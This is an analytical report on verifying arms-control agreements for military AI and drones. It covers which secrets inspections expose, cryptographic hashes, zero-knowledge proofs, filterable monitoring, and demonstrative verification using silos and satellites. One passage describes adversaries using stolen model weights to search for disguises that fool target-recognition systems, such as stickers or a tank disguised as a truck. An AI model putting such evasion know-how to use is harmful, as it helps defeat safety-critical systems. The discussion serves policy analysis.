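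*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* observes that a host can confiscate an inspector's notes but can't find out what the inspector remembers. It argues that states need "demonstrable control" over information, meaning proof of what the other side can collect and has collected. A fixed camera gives more control than a person because the parties can agree on its direction and resolution. Old, familiar equipment is often better than the newest sensor, whose owner may not want to explain how it works.

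### The secrets inside a military AI system

Türkiye refused in advance to share proprietary material, naming source code and training data. An army would protect more than these, and several organisations may own the material.

| Item | What it could show a verifier | What an enemy could do with it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether software can fire without a person's order | Find faults to attack or jam | The manufacturer and its suppliers |
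| Model weights, the numbers that training produced | What the model recognises, if inspectors can test it | Copy the model, or search for disguises that fool it | The AI developer, sometimes the army |
| Training data | Which targets the developers taught it to find | Learn what the army's sensors can see | The army, intelligence agencies, contractors and allies |
| Mission data | Who chose a target, and when | Study tactics and reaction times | The army |
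| Operating areas | Whether a drone stayed where it was allowed | Find and attack its crews | The army, and any country hosting it |

Model weights are especially risky to share because an enemy that has them can test millions of disguises on its own computers before using one in battle. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes experiments in which specially designed stickers made an AI misidentify a street sign. At a 2019 meeting, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann suggested that an adversary might similarly make a tank look like a delivery truck.

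A government may be unable to give inspectors full access to a military AI system because it doesn't own every part. The company that trained its drones' target-recognition model may have licensed the model without the weights, and a foreign company may need its own government's permission to show them to anyone. Daley notes that laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers and intelligence agencies would all have a part in verifying an AI agreement, each with its own secrets and incentives. States could avoid some of these problems by writing inspection rights into their contracts before they buy. They would find it harder to add such rights for drones that soldiers have already assembled from commercial parts.

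### Hashes and delayed release

A cryptographic hash lets a state commit to a file without showing it. The hash protects a large program well because nobody can guess the whole program, but a rival can guess a short entry. If an army publishes the hash of one depot's name, for example, a rival can hash the names of all 40 known depots and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it, and to reveal the number only when the entry comes up for inspection.

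Hashes also only postpone the question of access, because someone has to see the file eventually.

Delaying that disclosure makes it safer when the information goes out of date, as a drone crew's position does, and Altmann's scheme for attack records relies on this. Delay helps less with code, weights and training data, which may stay in service for years. Video from a single mission can also reveal how sharp a camera is, even long after the crew has moved. Daley adds that states have to consider what a rival's future AI might infer from data the rival stores today.

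### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* mentions its use for nuclear warheads, where inspectors want to confirm that two objects are the same without learning their design. One version works by cancellation:

1. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with counts that are the reverse of a genuine warhead's pattern.
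2. The inspector decides which set to use on a warhead known to be genuine and which on the one under test.
3. If the warheads match, the pattern and its reverse cancel out, and every detector shows the same total.
4. If the tested warhead is a fake, a pattern appears.

A host could try to disguise a fake warhead by loading one set differently, but each attempt would have a 50% chance of being exposed, because the inspector might use that set on the genuine warhead.

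Software is easier to compare than warheads because it only requires comparing two hashes. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful for showing that a secret program has a certain property, such as rejecting every fire command that lacks a valid signature. Cryptographers can already produce such proofs for small programs and modest neural networks, though doing so takes a lot of computation. The short checkpoint program that Mittelsteadt proposed would be a reasonable candidate for such a proof.

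The proof would apply to a file, so inspectors would still need to know that the drone was running that file. The parties would also have to write the property as an exact mathematical statement, which is possible for "reject unsigned commands" but not for "leave the decision to a human". Daley argues that even with a perfect proof, a government would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

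### Can states filter out the secrets?

Daley proposes a broader standard, filterability. A monitoring system is filterable if the parties can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The chemical weapons rule against keeping irrelevant material has the same purpose, but the inspected state has to trust inspectors to obey it.

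A filterable check on the brigade might use a reader that both sides had built. It would take the hash of the drone's checkpoint program, show a green or red light, and erase everything else in front of the host. But if inspectors used it often, a rival would learn how frequently the army updates its drones from the red lights after each software update, and perhaps when it was preparing to use them. Daley gives a similar example from data centres, where a series of reports on chip use could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments.

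There is still little evidence that sensitive information can be filtered out of what inspectors learn. Daley cites a method that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says that nobody has shown it can protect a whole monitoring system from a hostile state. The method also can't restrict what a rival learns from its own satellites and spies and then combines with the inspection data.

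*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* expects AI analysis to make states more reluctant to share data of any kind. A host used to know roughly which facts it had to hide, but if it can't tell what a rival's software might infer from a harmless-looking record, it has reason to withhold that record too. Daley warns of a cycle in which states restrict data for fear of spying, the gaps create doubt about compliance, and critics use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

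### Showing compliance without inspectors

A state can also choose what to reveal and prove it by itself. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, call this demonstrative verification. Their main example is a state that has 300 missile silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them:

1. The state publishes a list of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a hash of each entry.
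3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, picks two entries, and the state reveals which silos they are. Picking two gives some protection against listing the same silo twice.
4. A second random choice selects one of the two. The next day, the state opens it for commercial satellites to photograph.

After ten years, the state would have shown only 20 empty silos. If it secretly kept 150 missiles in place, 50 of the 200 entries would be false, and each demonstration would have a one-in-four chance of picking one. The chance of exposure would be about 68 per cent after two years and 94 per cent after five. Patton and Podvig say that a day's notice leaves too little time to empty a silo. But they estimate that removing the warheads takes several hours and removing the missile several more, so the method also seems to rely on satellites noticing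 the crew.

Satellites can't photograph software, so the silo procedure would not show whether a drone is autonomous. It could work for launch containers or hangars that a state had promised to keep empty. A second proposal from Patton and Podvig fits drones better. A state would block the doors of its nuclear weapon stores with metal containers or radar reflectors, and radar satellites would detect if anyone moved them. An army could do this at its main drone and warhead depots during a crisis to show that it was not preparing an attack. A rival would still worry about drones in barns, but it could see if the army was emptying a large depot, which it normally can't.

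Demonstrative verification needs no treaty and no foreign visitors, and the state decides what to risk revealing. But the state can also choose flattering evidence unless the procedure is strict and random. In January 2019, Russia invited foreign military attachés to see the cruise missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty. The United States and its main allies did not attend, and the display did not resolve the dispute. Demonstrative verification itself is still only a proposal. Patton and Podvig outline field experiments to test it but do not discuss AI.

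### Three inspections or seven

Better methods would narrow the disagreement over inspections, but governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some tremors would require an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

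Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty was acceptable and how much spying an inspection would allow. According to Daley, no scientist had calculated either one. The two countries also disagreed on other matters, including how inspectors would work, so compromising on five might not have saved the talks. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

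Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The physics was sound, but nobody knew whether a state could dig such a cavity and fire a bomb in it unnoticed. Daley expects critics of AI agreements to cite unlikely methods of cheating in the same way. They could cite many for drones, since an army really could rewire its aircraft overnight or train a soldier to press a button when a light comes on. Negotiators could apply Nitze's test to each method and set aside those that would not allow a militarily significant violation.

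### Agreements without any oversight

States often sign arms control agreements without settling what they will show inspectors or share. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and sorted them into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth level has no oversight and is the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

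The count gives a minor border arrangement the same weight as START I, and it doesn't show how many of the unsupervised agreements failed. Some may not have needed inspectors, like the interwar naval treaties, which held back competition in large warships for more than a decade. An agreement without oversight is more worrying when violations are invisible, as they are with biological weapons and would be with drone software.

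Independent checking has also become rare. Wan and colleagues count 17 agreements with it from the 1990s and none from the 2000s, and they attribute the decline to a loss of trust between the major powers. The model suggests a somewhat different explanation. A state that can observe cheating doesn't need to trust its rival to comply, but it does need confidence that the rival won't use an inspection to prepare an attack. States that are fighting each other, or expect to, rarely have that confidence. If the CCW elements agreed in September 2026 became a treaty without additions, it would rank at or near the bottom of the scale.
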